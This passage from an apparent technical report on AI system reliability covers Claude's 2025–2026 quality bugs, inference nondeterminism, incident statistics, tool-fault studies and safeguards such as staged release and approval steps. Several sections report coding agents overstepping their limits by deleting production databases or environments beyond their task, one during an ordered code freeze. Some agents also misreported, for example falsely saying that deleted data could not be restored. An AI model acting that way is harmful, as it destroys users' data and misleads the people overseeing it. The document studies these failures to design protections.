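Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, has engineers try the new version, and gives it to a small group of users. None of this revealed the bugs. According to Anthropic, Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so a corrupted token in the middle of an answer may not change the final result. Researchers who injected bit flips into language models found the same kind of recovery.

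The difficulty was also partly statistical. Suppose an evaluation asks 1,000 new questions each time and the model normally gets 80% right. Chance alone typically moves the score by about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of requests go to misconfigured servers and every one of those answers is wrong, the score drops by about 0.6 points, which is too small to distinguish from chance variation. Even if 16% of requests went to those servers, the score would drop by only 0.8 points if the servers still got 75% right.

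The complaints were just as hard to interpret. The three bugs had different symptoms, affected different models and began at different times, so the reports seemed contradictory. Anthropic's privacy rules also limit when engineers can read conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback, which made it harder to find examples. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them to that day's change in how requests were distributed.

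Almost everything known about the size of Anthropic's problem comes from Anthropic itself, because measuring it from outside would have required knowing how good each answer should have been. An outside company could measure Cloudflare's outage because an error page is wrong whatever the visitor asked for.

### One prompt, 80 different answers

A language model can answer the same prompt differently even when nothing is broken, so a difference between new and old answers doesn't prove there is a fault. Some of this variation is deliberate, because the model draws its tokens at random. An operator can turn this randomness off by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the model always take the most likely token, but the answers still vary.

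Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces this to the order of additions, which matters because computers round each result. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits can get two different totals for 1,000 + 4 + 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way and ends with 1,000. If it adds 4 + 4 first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

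Thinking Machines, an AI company, shows that the unpredictable order in which a chip's parallel processors finish is mostly not why a trained language model gives different outputs for the same input, although many engineers blame it. A GPU that repeats the same matrix multiplication on the same numbers gets the same result each time, down to the last bit.

The batch size changes with the number of requests. When a server has many requests, each core of the chip can work out a whole sum on its own. With few requests, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. This changes the order of the additions, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment.

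To measure the effect, Thinking Machines gave a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to his date of birth. His birthplace came next, as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in the other eight.

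Both answers are true, so neither is a failure. A rounding difference had decided a near tie between two tokens, and each answer then continued from its own wording. Rounding could also decide a near tie between labels in the crack detector, but one photograph's label doesn't affect the next.

Thinking Machines then rewrote the calculations so that the order of additions no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers came out identical. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the improved version, although the company had done little to speed it up. ByteDance fixes the order of additions during training and reported a far smaller slowdown there.

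### Staged release and reference outputs

Engineers limit the damage from a bad update by releasing updates in stages. They first give an update to a small "canary" group, perhaps 1% of users or machines, and compare that group with everyone else. If something goes wrong, they roll back the change by returning to the previous version.

Cloudflare released the permission change to its database machines gradually, but every bad file that the updated machines produced went to the entire network. The gradual release made the failure intermittent and harder to diagnose without limiting the damage. Releasing the feature files in stages would have helped more. Cloudflare needs to distribute those files quickly because bots change their tactics quickly, but even a one-minute trial on a few machines would probably have caught a file that made them crash.

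A canary group gives a much weaker signal when the failure is a slightly worse answer. If a bug spoils one answer in 1,000 and the canary group sends 1,000 requests, there is a 37% chance that nobody in the group gets a bad answer. Anyone who does get one has to recognise and report it.

A more direct test is to save reference outputs for a fixed set of inputs and check that a new version reproduces them. An engineer could test the crack detector with the same reference photographs that can reveal a corrupted chip. If the report writer produces a different sentence, the cause might be a bug or just a busier server than last time. With fixed-order arithmetic, any difference would have to come from a change in the software, the hardware or the model.

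Even that test would miss some bugs unless it ran on the live service. Claude's compiler fault depended on the batch size and could disappear when debugging tools were on, so a lightly loaded test machine might have given correct answers. The first bug was in the routing, so a test sent directly to the right server would have missed it. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added a narrower check for unexpected characters in the output.

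### Three changes to a coding agent

Anthropic had a similar problem in the spring of 2026, this time in the harness of Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* names three changes that users experienced as a decline in the model:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because long pauses made the program look frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
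- On 26 March, it released a change to the way the program stores past reasoning. The change contained a bug, which Anthropic fixed on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added an instruction that limited the agent to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final response. It removed the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop in one evaluation.

Only the second was a bug in the ordinary sense. The first did what Anthropic intended, but users preferred better answers to faster ones. Avižienis and colleagues would still call it a failure, because the specification was wrong.

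The bug affected sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. When the user returned, Claude Code was supposed to delete the agent's old reasoning once, to make the session cheaper to resume. Instead, it deleted all but the latest piece of reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. The agent kept working but gradually lost the reasons for its earlier decisions, so it repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Each deletion also forced the system to reprocess text it could otherwise have reused, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

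Such a bug could be serious for the railway's repair agent. The agent might close the line, wait two hours for a crew, and then have a record of closing the line but not of the reason. It might then reasonably decide to reopen the line.

Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and Anthropic's own use of the program all failed to catch the bug. It affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments hid it from many of the company's engineers. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. About six months after the company had promised more sensitive evaluations, its tests again failed at first to reproduce the problems users reported.

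Willison (2026), in a blog post also titled *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, notes that the complaints were well founded and that the models did not cause the problems. Anthropic now plans to be more gradual in releasing changes that might affect quality, and to let them run for a while before wider release. It also wants more of its staff to use the same version as the public.

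### When the data change and the software does not

A staged release can't catch a decline that begins without a release. A conventional model is trained on examples collected at a certain time, and the conditions it is used in may slowly stop resembling them. Engineers call this data drift. The crack detector might be trained on summer photographs and then used in November, when there are wet leaves and the sun is low. It would miss more cracks even though its program and weights hadn't changed.

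Drift is hard to notice because nobody knows the right answers at the time. Suppose the detector normally flags 20 photographs a night and the number falls to 12. The track may be in better condition, or the detector may be missing eight cracks. The railway will find out only when inspectors walk the line, perhaps weeks later. In the meantime, it can check whether the photographs have become darker or the scores have shifted, but neither change would prove that the labels are wrong.

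In *Nothing to Recommend It* (2021), Underwood, who led reliability engineering for machine learning at Google, described an outage based on a real one, with the details changed. A malfunctioning model seriously damages the company, and neither the cause nor the timeline of the outage is clear. Underwood adds in his slides that model quality is hard to monitor, so the public is often the first to notice an incident. He was talking about machine learning in general, four years before Anthropic's users noticed the decline in Claude.

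A conventional model can even appear to improve when it fails, if it returns a default output (Talagala, 2020). For example, a crack detector that labelled every photograph "sound" without examining it would finish early and never raise a false alarm.

The engineers interviewed for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022) keep their models reliable by retraining them on fresh data, rolling back bad versions, taking turns on call and adding fixed rules that block wrong outputs. Rolling back is little use against drift, because the previous version was trained on even older data. Retraining helps if the new examples have correct labels. Drift can affect a generative model too, for example if the railway introduces equipment that did not appear in the report writer's training data.

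### Outages at Google and Microsoft

The incidents at Cloudflare and Anthropic became public because they were large or drew many complaints, so they can't show which failures are most common. Two studies of companies' internal records, one on conventional machine learning and one on generative services, give a broader view.

In *How ML Breaks*, Papasian and Underwood (2020) drew on almost 15 years of experience to examine outages in one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines, a chain of programs that continuously processes data and updates models. Most did not stem from machine learning and had more to do with the pipeline running on many machines at once. McGlohon (2021), another Google engineer, likewise says that the usual causes are not specific to machine learning, and lists poorly validated releases, overload, and unexpected interactions between systems. Cloudflare's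 outage, in which a database permission change crashed a proxy, would fit the last group.

For generative services, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. They sorted the serious incidents by cause:

| Cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | Worn-out GPUs, network and storage faults |
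| Configuration | 24.5% | Engineers set up far too few copies of a model during maintenance |
| Code bugs | 21.5% | A service accepts a badly formatted dataset and passes it on |
| Customers' usage | 14.1% | A customer's inefficient queries overload a processor |
| Operators' mistakes | 12.7% | Someone uses expired credentials |

None of these categories is a flaw in a trained model. Within code bugs, data that a model can't handle (6.7% of all incidents) and faulty filters for harmful content (2.2%) are fairly specific to AI. Most of the rest could happen in any large online service, although the effects can be unusual in an AI service. For instance, a worn-out GPU may return gibberish instead of an error.

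Most failures of generative services are also easy to notice. In 49.8% of the serious incidents, the service was slow or some of its functions failed, and in 35.7% the company or a customer couldn't deploy a model or other resource. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, such as poor answers or a malfunctioning content filter. This share is probably too low, because Chen and colleagues included only incidents that Microsoft had rated as severe and explained in detail. A slight decline in answer quality might never get that much attention.

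Bugs caused 21.5% of the incidents, but engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code. Rollbacks, which are usually faster, ended 15.2%, and another 19.7% cleared up without intervention. On average, the generative AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to resolve as those in Microsoft's other cloud services.

People, rather than automatic monitors, detected 38.3% of the incidents in generative services, compared with 13.7% in the other services. False alarms made up 11.0% of the incidents that monitors reported in the generative services and 3.8% in the others. People may detect more of the generative incidents partly because bad text is harder for a program to recognise than a crash. Chen and colleagues say that users often report invalid output first.

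But that can't explain the whole difference. If people had reported every incident with invalid output and 13.7% of the rest, as in ordinary services, they would have detected only about 26% of incidents. This estimate is rough because the share with invalid output comes from the serious incidents alone. The remaining gap probably reflects how new the services were. Of these services, 45.9% were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had about 26 different monitors for every 100 incidents that monitors detected, compared with 74 in its other services. Detection may well have improved since February 2024, when the records end.

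## Tool faults and destructive repairs by software agents

A tool's bad answer often reaches only the agent, which may act on it within seconds, whereas users could read Claude's answers and complain when they got worse. The damage from a tool fault therefore depends on whether the agent detects it and what the agent does next.

### One fault in the middle of a task

Kraishan measured both on 24 tasks from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark with simulated services for travel booking, share trading, file storage and other work. The six models tested were an ordinary and a reasoning version from each of the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families. A reasoning model writes out its deliberations before it answers. The test software injected at most one fault in each of 1,920 trials. A separate language model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the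 tool's reply as a problem. Its judgments matched a human's 85.9% of the time on a sample of 92 trials.

| Fault | Trials in which it occurred | Agent treated the reply as a problem | Same final state as a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 99% | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 71% | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 74% | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Wrong value in a valid format | 97% | 58.8% | 60.4% |
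| None | n/a | 26.8% | 63.3% |

Agents recognised about nine in ten obvious faults but fewer than six in ten wrong values. The lower figure overstates their ability to detect wrong values, because they also objected to 26.8% of correct replies. If they objected to wrong values by chance at the same rate, they detected only about 44% of them.

The missing-tool and renamed-parameter faults occurred in only 71% and 74% of their trials because each affected a single tool that some agents never called. Kraishan left out the trials where the fault didn't occur, so the two rows describe only runs in which the agent called the faulty tool. These faults also tended to occur later in the task. Timeouts and wrong values typically occurred at the same step, so the fairest comparison is between those two.

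Even without faults, two runs of the same model on the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, which is the baseline for the last column. Compared with that, only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery. The measure covers only what the agent changed in the simulated services, so the result for wrong values may understate the harm. If the railway's repair agent read a wrong number of free crews and passed it on to the maintenance office, the depot's records would not change, and the trial would count as a recovery.

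The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed their next action 10.4 points more often but did not recover more often. Kraishan also told one pair of models to check every result, which made no measurable difference.

### Services that ignore part of the question

Real services also return wrong values like the ones Kraishan invented. For *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent requests containing plausible mistakes to 15 public research databases. Eleven answered at least one of these requests with a normal-looking but wrong result. Ten ignored a misnamed filter and counted every record, and one of those counts was 691 times too large. Six of the 14 services where the researchers could test page sizes returned fewer records than requested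 without reporting an error.

Suppose the repair agent asks how many inspection records at kilometre 41 mention a cracked rail, but it uses the wrong name for the field that records cracks. A service that ignores unrecognised filters would count every record there. The result is a valid number that doesn't reveal the mistake, but the agent can detect it by also asking for the number of records without cracks and the total. If 20 of the 500 records mention a crack, the correct counts are 20 and 480, which add up to 500. A service that ignores the filter returns 500 for all three queries, so the first two counts add up to 1,000 instead of the 500 given as the total.

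Dip and colleagues built SilentGuard, a system in which the harness sends these extra questions itself. If a result fails the check twice, the harness withholds the number from the model. To test the system, they used a catalogue of 400 invented records, injected faults, and had seven openly available models count the records that met certain conditions.

| What happens after a failed check | Average share of wrong answers | Range across models |
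|---|---|---|
| No check at all | 74.0% | 32–87% |
| The harness warns the agent | 70.1% | 19–87% |
| The harness warns, and the agent may answer "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 0–59% |
| The harness withholds the number | 1.7% | 0–4% |

The warning alone had little effect. The agents' stated confidence fell, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but the agents still gave the number. Adding a sentence that allowed them to give no answer cut the wrong answers from 70.1% to 18.2%. The same permission without a check had almost no effect (73.3% wrong), so the agents needed both a reason to doubt the number and permission to leave it out. Even with both, the result depended heavily on the model, whereas withholding the number worked for all seven models.

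SilentGuard prevents wrong answers mostly by giving no answer. When there was a fault, it also reduced the share of correct answers from 16.4% to 2.4%. That loss is usually acceptable when an agent is about to delete something, but it might not be for a user who only wants a rough number.

On live services, a much simpler check did as well as SilentGuard. The researchers gave agents documentation for nine real databases with one filter name changed, and 89.8% of the agents' answers were wrong. SilentGuard reduced this to 21.3%, and rejecting any parameter name not on the service's published list reduced it to 21.0%.

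The checks can't detect a fault that is consistent with itself. If a search for "crack" also matches "crack repaired", the unwanted records move from one group to the other, and the two groups still add up to the correct total. The checks also miss a filter that the agent omitted. They can raise a false alarm when some records have a blank field, because those records belong to neither group. After finishing the system, the researchers wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5%, a much smaller improvement than on the faults SilentGuard was designed for.

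Larger models also gave wrong counts. Without a check, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 did so in 59% to 89% of the runs with a fault. Outsiders can't verify these results because the researchers ran the tests on the internal platform of their employer, the drug company Genentech, which doesn't allow them to release the logs.

Dip and colleagues also let the harness repair a suspicious count by recalculating it with a different method. This recovered many correct counts on the faults they had planned for. On the six new faults, 49 of the repaired counts were wrong even though the harness had marked them as verified.

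### How an empty list leads to a deletion

A wrong count in an answer leaves the records unchanged, but an agent that can write to the database may also try to repair it. Suppose the repair agent looks up the open repair orders for line 7 while the railway's maintenance database is restarting. For those few seconds, the database returns an empty list for every query instead of an error message.

| What the agent does | Reply | What the database really contains |
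|---|---|---|
| Asks for the open orders | Success, no records | 40 orders |
| Assumes the orders are lost and recreates them from old inspection reports | Success, 40 orders created | 80 orders, two for each repair |
| Asks for the list again | 80 orders | 80 orders |
| Deletes the 40 older orders as duplicates | Success | 40 new orders, without crew bookings or notes |
| Counts the orders and reports that it has restored them | 40 orders | 40 new orders |

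The empty reply changed nothing in the database, and every later reply was accurate. The agent caused all the damage while trying to repair a loss that had not happened. The original orders recorded which crews had accepted which jobs and what they had already fixed, and the inspection reports did not contain that information. The agent's final check passed because it only counted the orders.

If the report writer had received the same empty list, it would have written that line 7 had no open repairs, which could do harm if a manager cancelled a crew as a result. But the orders would still exist, and the next report would probably be right. An error message in place of the empty list would have protected the agent too, since the agents in Kraishan's study recognised most error messages. SilentGuard's sum would not have caught the fault, because 0 + 0 = 0. A better test would be for the agent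 to request records that must exist, such as last year's completed orders, and stop if that list is also empty.

### A missing file and a deleted course platform

Something similar happened on 26 February 2026 to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who runs DataTalks.Club, which offers online courses. He describes it in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. He was using Anthropic's Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent worked through Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud resources according to a written description. Terraform records what it has created in a state file, which Grigorev had left on his old computer.

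Without the file, Terraform proceeded as if no equipment existed and began to build everything again. It gave no error, because this is the correct behavior for a new project. Grigorev noticed that the list of new equipment was far too long and stopped the build, but Terraform had already created some duplicates. He told the agent to delete only the duplicates.

While the agent was working, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer so that the agent could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the course platform's live resources. It then said that deleting everything through Terraform would be "cleaner and simpler". Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. The command deleted the platform's database, network and servers, along with the automatic backups he could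 see.

The database held two and a half years of students' work, and one table alone had 1,943,200 rows. AWS support found a backup that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion.

Grigorev blames himself, and his account gives good reasons to. He had put two projects into one Terraform setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, against the agent's advice, and had not fully tested whether he could restore a backup. Fortune (2026) also traces the deletion to a setup mistake on his new laptop. But the agent, whose task was to delete a few duplicates, chose a command that deleted everything in the state file, and it doesn't seem to have checked what the file contained. The account includes the times and the sequence of commands, so it is better evidence than most reports of this kind, although it is still one person's story.

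### Replit's deleted production database

The best-known case is older and less well documented. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app on Replit, whose agent writes software from a user's descriptions. On the ninth day, he found that the agent had deleted the production database, which held the app's live data.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by NDTV that an agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and said that this should never be possible. The agent was supposed to be working on a test version. SaaStr says that the test version and the live app shared one database, and that it had not known this.

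Much of the rest of the account comes from Lemkin. According to SaaStr, he had ordered a freeze on all changes and warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The freeze existed only as text in the conversation, and SaaStr says Replit had no way to enforce one. The agent still had permission to delete the data. This fits the SilentGuard results, in which a warning to the model was far less effective than a rule in the harness.

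Other details come from the agent itself. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* quotes the agent's statement that it had wiped records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. The agent also wrote that it had "panicked" when its queries returned nothing. If that is right, Replit's case began with an empty result, much like the one on line 7. But a language model can write a convincing explanation that doesn't match what happened, especially when an angry user asks for one. A log showing the order of the queries and the deletion would settle the question. Masad promised a postmortem, but Replit does not appear to have published one.

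The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that Replit's rollback function had worked, while Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. SaaStr says the agent did not have access to Replit's own documentation on rollbacks. Its false answer could have done more harm than the deletion if Lemkin had believed it and given up on the data. After a failure like this, the user should ask the provider rather than the agent what can be recovered.

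### The AWS interruption and the Kiro agent

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported on an interruption at AWS the previous December. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes. The agent reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and a system that customers use was down for 13 hours. Amazon disputes that this was an AI failure.

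Amazon confirms what it calls a brief interruption. It says the interruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers contacted the company about it. It blames "misconfigured access controls" and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer was using a role with broader permissions than expected.

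Amazon neither confirms nor denies in its statement that Kiro deleted the environment, and it does not say how long the interruption lasted. It calls the newspaper's claim of a second AWS outage "entirely false". PC Gamer quotes one of the unnamed sources, a senior AWS employee, who spoke of at least two outages and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Outsiders cannot tell who is right about the second outage.

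The two accounts of the December event are compatible. The permissions made the deletion possible, and the agent, if the sources are right, decided to carry it out. An engineer with the same role could also have deleted the environment, but few would choose to fix a live service that way. Amazon also says that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. If so, someone either approved the deletion or had turned the default off, and the company does not say which. Its remedy included mandatory peer review for access to production systems, so it evidently no longer thought one engineer's judgement was enough.

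### A token that opened the whole account

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent in the program Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, used a single command to delete the production data of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms. Railway, the company that hosted the data, has confirmed some details of the deletion.

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, said at first that the backups were gone too. Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that only a three-month-old copy was left and that Crane was rebuilding bookings from payment records and emails. Live Science reported in *'I violated every principle I was given'* that some rental firms could not find the records of customers who had come to collect a car. In the hosting company's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company later recovered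 everything and that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable.

Abdelwahab explains that the agent could delete the data because it found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on the user's computer. The host offers tokens for a single project, but this one gave access to the whole account. A person who deleted the same data on the host's website would have had 48 hours to undo it, but the agent sent the command directly, so the deletion took effect at once.

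Crane published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment. This explanation is plausible but has the same weakness as the one from Replit's agent.

### Permissions and undo

The most direct protection is to limit what an agent can do. Replit responded by giving each app separate databases for testing and live use, a change still in beta when Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* reported on it. An agent that can write only to the test database can't delete live data, even if it draws the wrong conclusion from an empty list.

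Narrow permissions take time to set up and interrupt work when they are too tight. Abdelwahab admits that the host's website made it easiest to create a token with too much access. Permissions also can't block an action the agent needs for its job. The repair agent must be able to close a line, so no permission setting will stop it from closing the wrong one. The railway could limit the agent to one closure at a time, but that would delay repairs after a storm.

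Undo limits the damage from actions the agent is allowed to take. After the PocketOS case, the host extended its 48-hour deletion delay to commands from programs, so the software marks the data and deletes it later. The host has to store the unwanted data for two more days, and a customer who needs to erase personal information immediately has to wait or use another route. Undo also works only for data. A signalling computer can reopen a line in seconds, but passengers have still lost the hour they spent waiting.

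A backup is useful only if the command that deletes the original can't also delete the backup. Grigorev's visible backups disappeared because they belonged to the database that Terraform deleted. He now keeps copies outside Terraform. Every night, a program tests the latest backup by building a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and running a simple query. The program then shuts the new database down, so he pays only for storage. Even a working backup lacks any data added after it was made. If the backup runs at 2 a.m. and the deletion happens at 11 p.m., 21 hours of students' work are missing.

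### Retries and half-finished work

A timeout is easier for an agent to notice than a wrong value, but the agent still doesn't know what failed. Suppose the repair agent orders a crew and gets no reply. The order may never have reached the depot, or the depot may have accepted it and only the confirmation got lost. Two crews may come if the agent orders again, and none may come if it doesn't.

Dip and colleagues measured how often a simple retry rule makes agents repeat actions. When the harness sent every call twice, agents completed 60.4% of tasks with one-time faults, compared with 47.6% with SilentGuard. But they also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run, compared with 0.24 times with SilentGuard. Retrying works well for calls that read data but badly for calls that place orders, because it can duplicate the order.

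Engineers solve this by making the operation idempotent, which means that doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. The agent gives the order a unique number, say 5017, and uses the same number when it tries again. If the depot already has order 5017, it returns the original confirmation and sends no second crew. An instruction like "add one crew to line 7" needs such a number because each repeat would otherwise add another crew, but "set line 7 to closed" is idempotent without one.

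The depot must store the numbers and check them, which many existing services don't do. The agent's harness also has to save each number before sending the order, so that it can reuse the number after a restart. The harness should not rely on the language model's context to keep the number, since a bug like the one in Claude Code could remove it.

Repeatable operations don't help if one step of a task succeeds and the next can't. Software for booking travel might undo the first step, cancelling the hotel if the flight is full. But suppose the agent has closed the line and the depot then replies that it has no crews until tomorrow. Reopening the line would send trains over a cracked rail. The harness needs a rule for each such case, and in this one it should leave the line closed and call a person.

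### Approval before irreversible steps

A person can also approve each dangerous step in advance. Grigorev now has the agent write a plan, which he reads before running the commands himself. He loses much of the agent's convenience, which seems reasonable for somebody who changes his servers occasionally. A company whose agents make thousands of changes a day could not work this way.

Such a company has to choose which steps need approval. If the repair agent takes 200 actions a day and five of them are hard to reverse, a manager can review those five in a few minutes. If she has to approve all 200, she will probably start approving them without reading them. Requests can also pile up faster than people can answer them, as they did when Waymo's cars sent requests for help during the San Francisco blackout.

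Approval is a useful safeguard only if the person approving knows what the action will do. Grigorev saw the agent's message before the deletion but had no reason to object, because it named the method and not the equipment that would be deleted. Terraform can list every item it is about to delete, but the command ran with automatic approval. A list that included the course database would probably have stopped him, as the long list of new equipment had an hour earlier. The harness should get this list from the system that will carry out the deletion, because the agent's own summary may repeat its mistake.

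### Errors that pass between agents

Some companies divide a task among several agents, for example one that looks up data, one that plans and one that checks, which creates more points where a fault can go unnoticed. If the first agent receives the empty list for line 7, it may report as fact that "line 7 has no repair orders" to the planner, which never sees the database's reply. A checking agent that queries the same database during the restart will get the same empty list and confirm the mistake.

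*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), by Cemri and colleagues, classifies the failures of multi-agent systems. According to Kraishan's summary, most of the failures came from how people had specified the agents' tasks and from poor coordination, and fewer came from the limits of the underlying model. A better model might therefore not help much if nobody has decided which agent may recreate missing orders.

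The experiments by Dip and colleagues suggest when a second model helps. They did not test full teams of agents, but in one setting a copy of the agent's own model reviewed each call before it ran. The agents still gave wrong answers in 73.8% of the runs with a fault, almost exactly the same share as without a reviewer. A different model that judged the results did little better when it could block suspicious results but had no extra queries to check them against (70.8% wrong), or when it had the results of those queries but could not block (71.2%). The share fell to 6.1% when the judge had both.

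## What testing and certification must show for each kind of system

Before the railway lets any of its three systems affect traffic, someone has to show that the system works well enough. This requires deciding what counts as one test, what counts as a failure, and how many tests are enough. Engineers settled these questions long ago for devices that do one fixed job. Their answers suit the crack detector fairly well but are harder to apply to the report writer and the repair agent.

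### One test and one failure

To test the crack detector, the railway gives it photographs of rails that inspectors have already examined and checks whether each label is right or wrong. An unchanged detector gives the same photograph the same label every time, so one run per photograph is enough. The railway should count missed cracks and false alarms separately, because a missed crack can derail a train while a false alarm wastes an inspection.

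Each test of the report-writing model samples only one report. The model may write a different report on the same inspection next time, so one good report shows only that it can write a good one. Someone also has to judge each report, and the computer scientist Ion Stoica notes in *Reliability in AI (Agentic) Systems* that language models rarely have a clear and complete specification to test against. The railway could at least specify part of the job, for example that a report must give the right kilometre post and must not invent defects.

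The judge, whether an inspector or another model, also makes mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 reports are bad. A judge that catches nine of them but also rejects 2% of the good ones would reject about 29 reports, almost three times as many as are bad. The railway would need inspectors to recheck a random sample of both the accepted and the rejected reports.

Each test of the repair agent is a complete run. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) showed how to grade a run automatically. The researchers had agents serve simulated customers of a shop and an airline, in tasks that each had only one correct outcome. An agent passed, whatever steps it took, if the database ended in exactly the correct state and the agent's replies contained the required information. The researchers acknowledge that an agent could pass after breaking a rule, for instance by returning an order without asking the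 customer to confirm.

This weakness would matter more on a railway. Suppose the correct final state is that line 7 is closed, one crew is on its way to kilometre 41, and nothing else has changed. An agent that reopened the line for ten minutes and closed it again would still end in that state, but a train could have crossed the crack while the line was open. The test therefore has to check the full log of actions as well as the final state.

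*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents Thinkingbox, a test system with 507 office tasks such as changing a booking or updating an insurance claim. Each run starts with a fresh copy of the database. The agent passes only if every hidden check succeeds, including checks for changes it should not have made. Many failed runs ended normally after valid tool calls, so a tester checking only the agent's messages or the format of its calls would have missed the failures.

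A run can also fail by costing too much. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* scores 15 agents on how consistently they use resources when repeating a task. The scores correspond to resource use that typically varied by about 21% to 39% of the average. The railway could set a spending limit and count any run that exceeds it as a failure.

### How many clean tests are enough

If a system fails with probability *p* in each independent test, the chance that it passes *n* tests in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. A system that fails 1% of the time would pass 300 tests in a row only about 5% of the time. After 300 clean tests, the railway can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. After *n* clean tests, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. One failure raises that limit to about 4.7/*n*, or 1.6% for 300 tests.

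The detector's hypothetical specification allows one false alarm per thousand images of sound rail. The railway could demonstrate this with 3,000 images and no false alarms, or with 10,000 images and at most four. The specification also requires the detector to flag every crack longer than five millimetres, but no number of tests can prove that it will. If it flagged all of 300 different cracked rails, the railway could say that it misses fewer than 1%. Collecting that many real cracks might take years on a well-maintained line.

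Testing an agent on new tasks is more informative than repeating the same ones, because an agent that fails a task once will often fail it again. Similarly, 30 photographs of the same crack are not 30 independent tests. Li and colleagues ran each of their 507 tasks 20 times, or 10,140 runs per model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. If all the runs had been independent, the standard error would have been below 0.5 points. The 10,140 runs provided about as much evidence about the average success rate as 610 independent runs would have.

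Counting failure-free hours cannot practically demonstrate very low failure rates. Showing that a device fails no more than 10⁻⁸ times an hour would take about 300 million failure-free hours, or 34,000 years for one device. Waymo's 3,000 cars would have to drive day and night for more than 11 years, with no change to their software. Demonstrating aviation's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, which Rabanser and colleagues cite, would take ten times as many hours.

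Engineers calculate such low rates by measuring how often parts fail and using fault injection to estimate what share of those faults would be dangerous. If a random fault occurs in the detector's chip once in a million hours, and 0.4% of such faults change a label, they would cause about 4 × 10⁻⁹ wrong labels an hour.

The calculation works because a changed label is easy to define. For the report writer, the share of dangerous faults depends partly on the judge. For the repair agent, it also depends on the agent's tools and what it is doing when the fault occurs.

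### Eight successes in a row

An agent that succeeds 90% of the time at a task will succeed eight times running in only 43% of cases (0.9⁸). Yao and colleagues introduced a measure for this called pass^*k*, the chance that all of *k* attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate is

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs out of *n*. Suppose the repair agent succeeds in four of five runs. Ten different pairs can be formed from the five runs, and six of them contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. The tester then averages the result over all tasks.

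Many benchmarks instead report pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. In the same example, pass@2 is 100%, because every pair contains a success. This measure suits a programmer who can test several versions of a program and keep the one that works. It doesn't suit the repair agent, which can't close five lines and keep the best closure. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026), a test of long tasks with connected services, makes the same point about agents whose calls have side effects.

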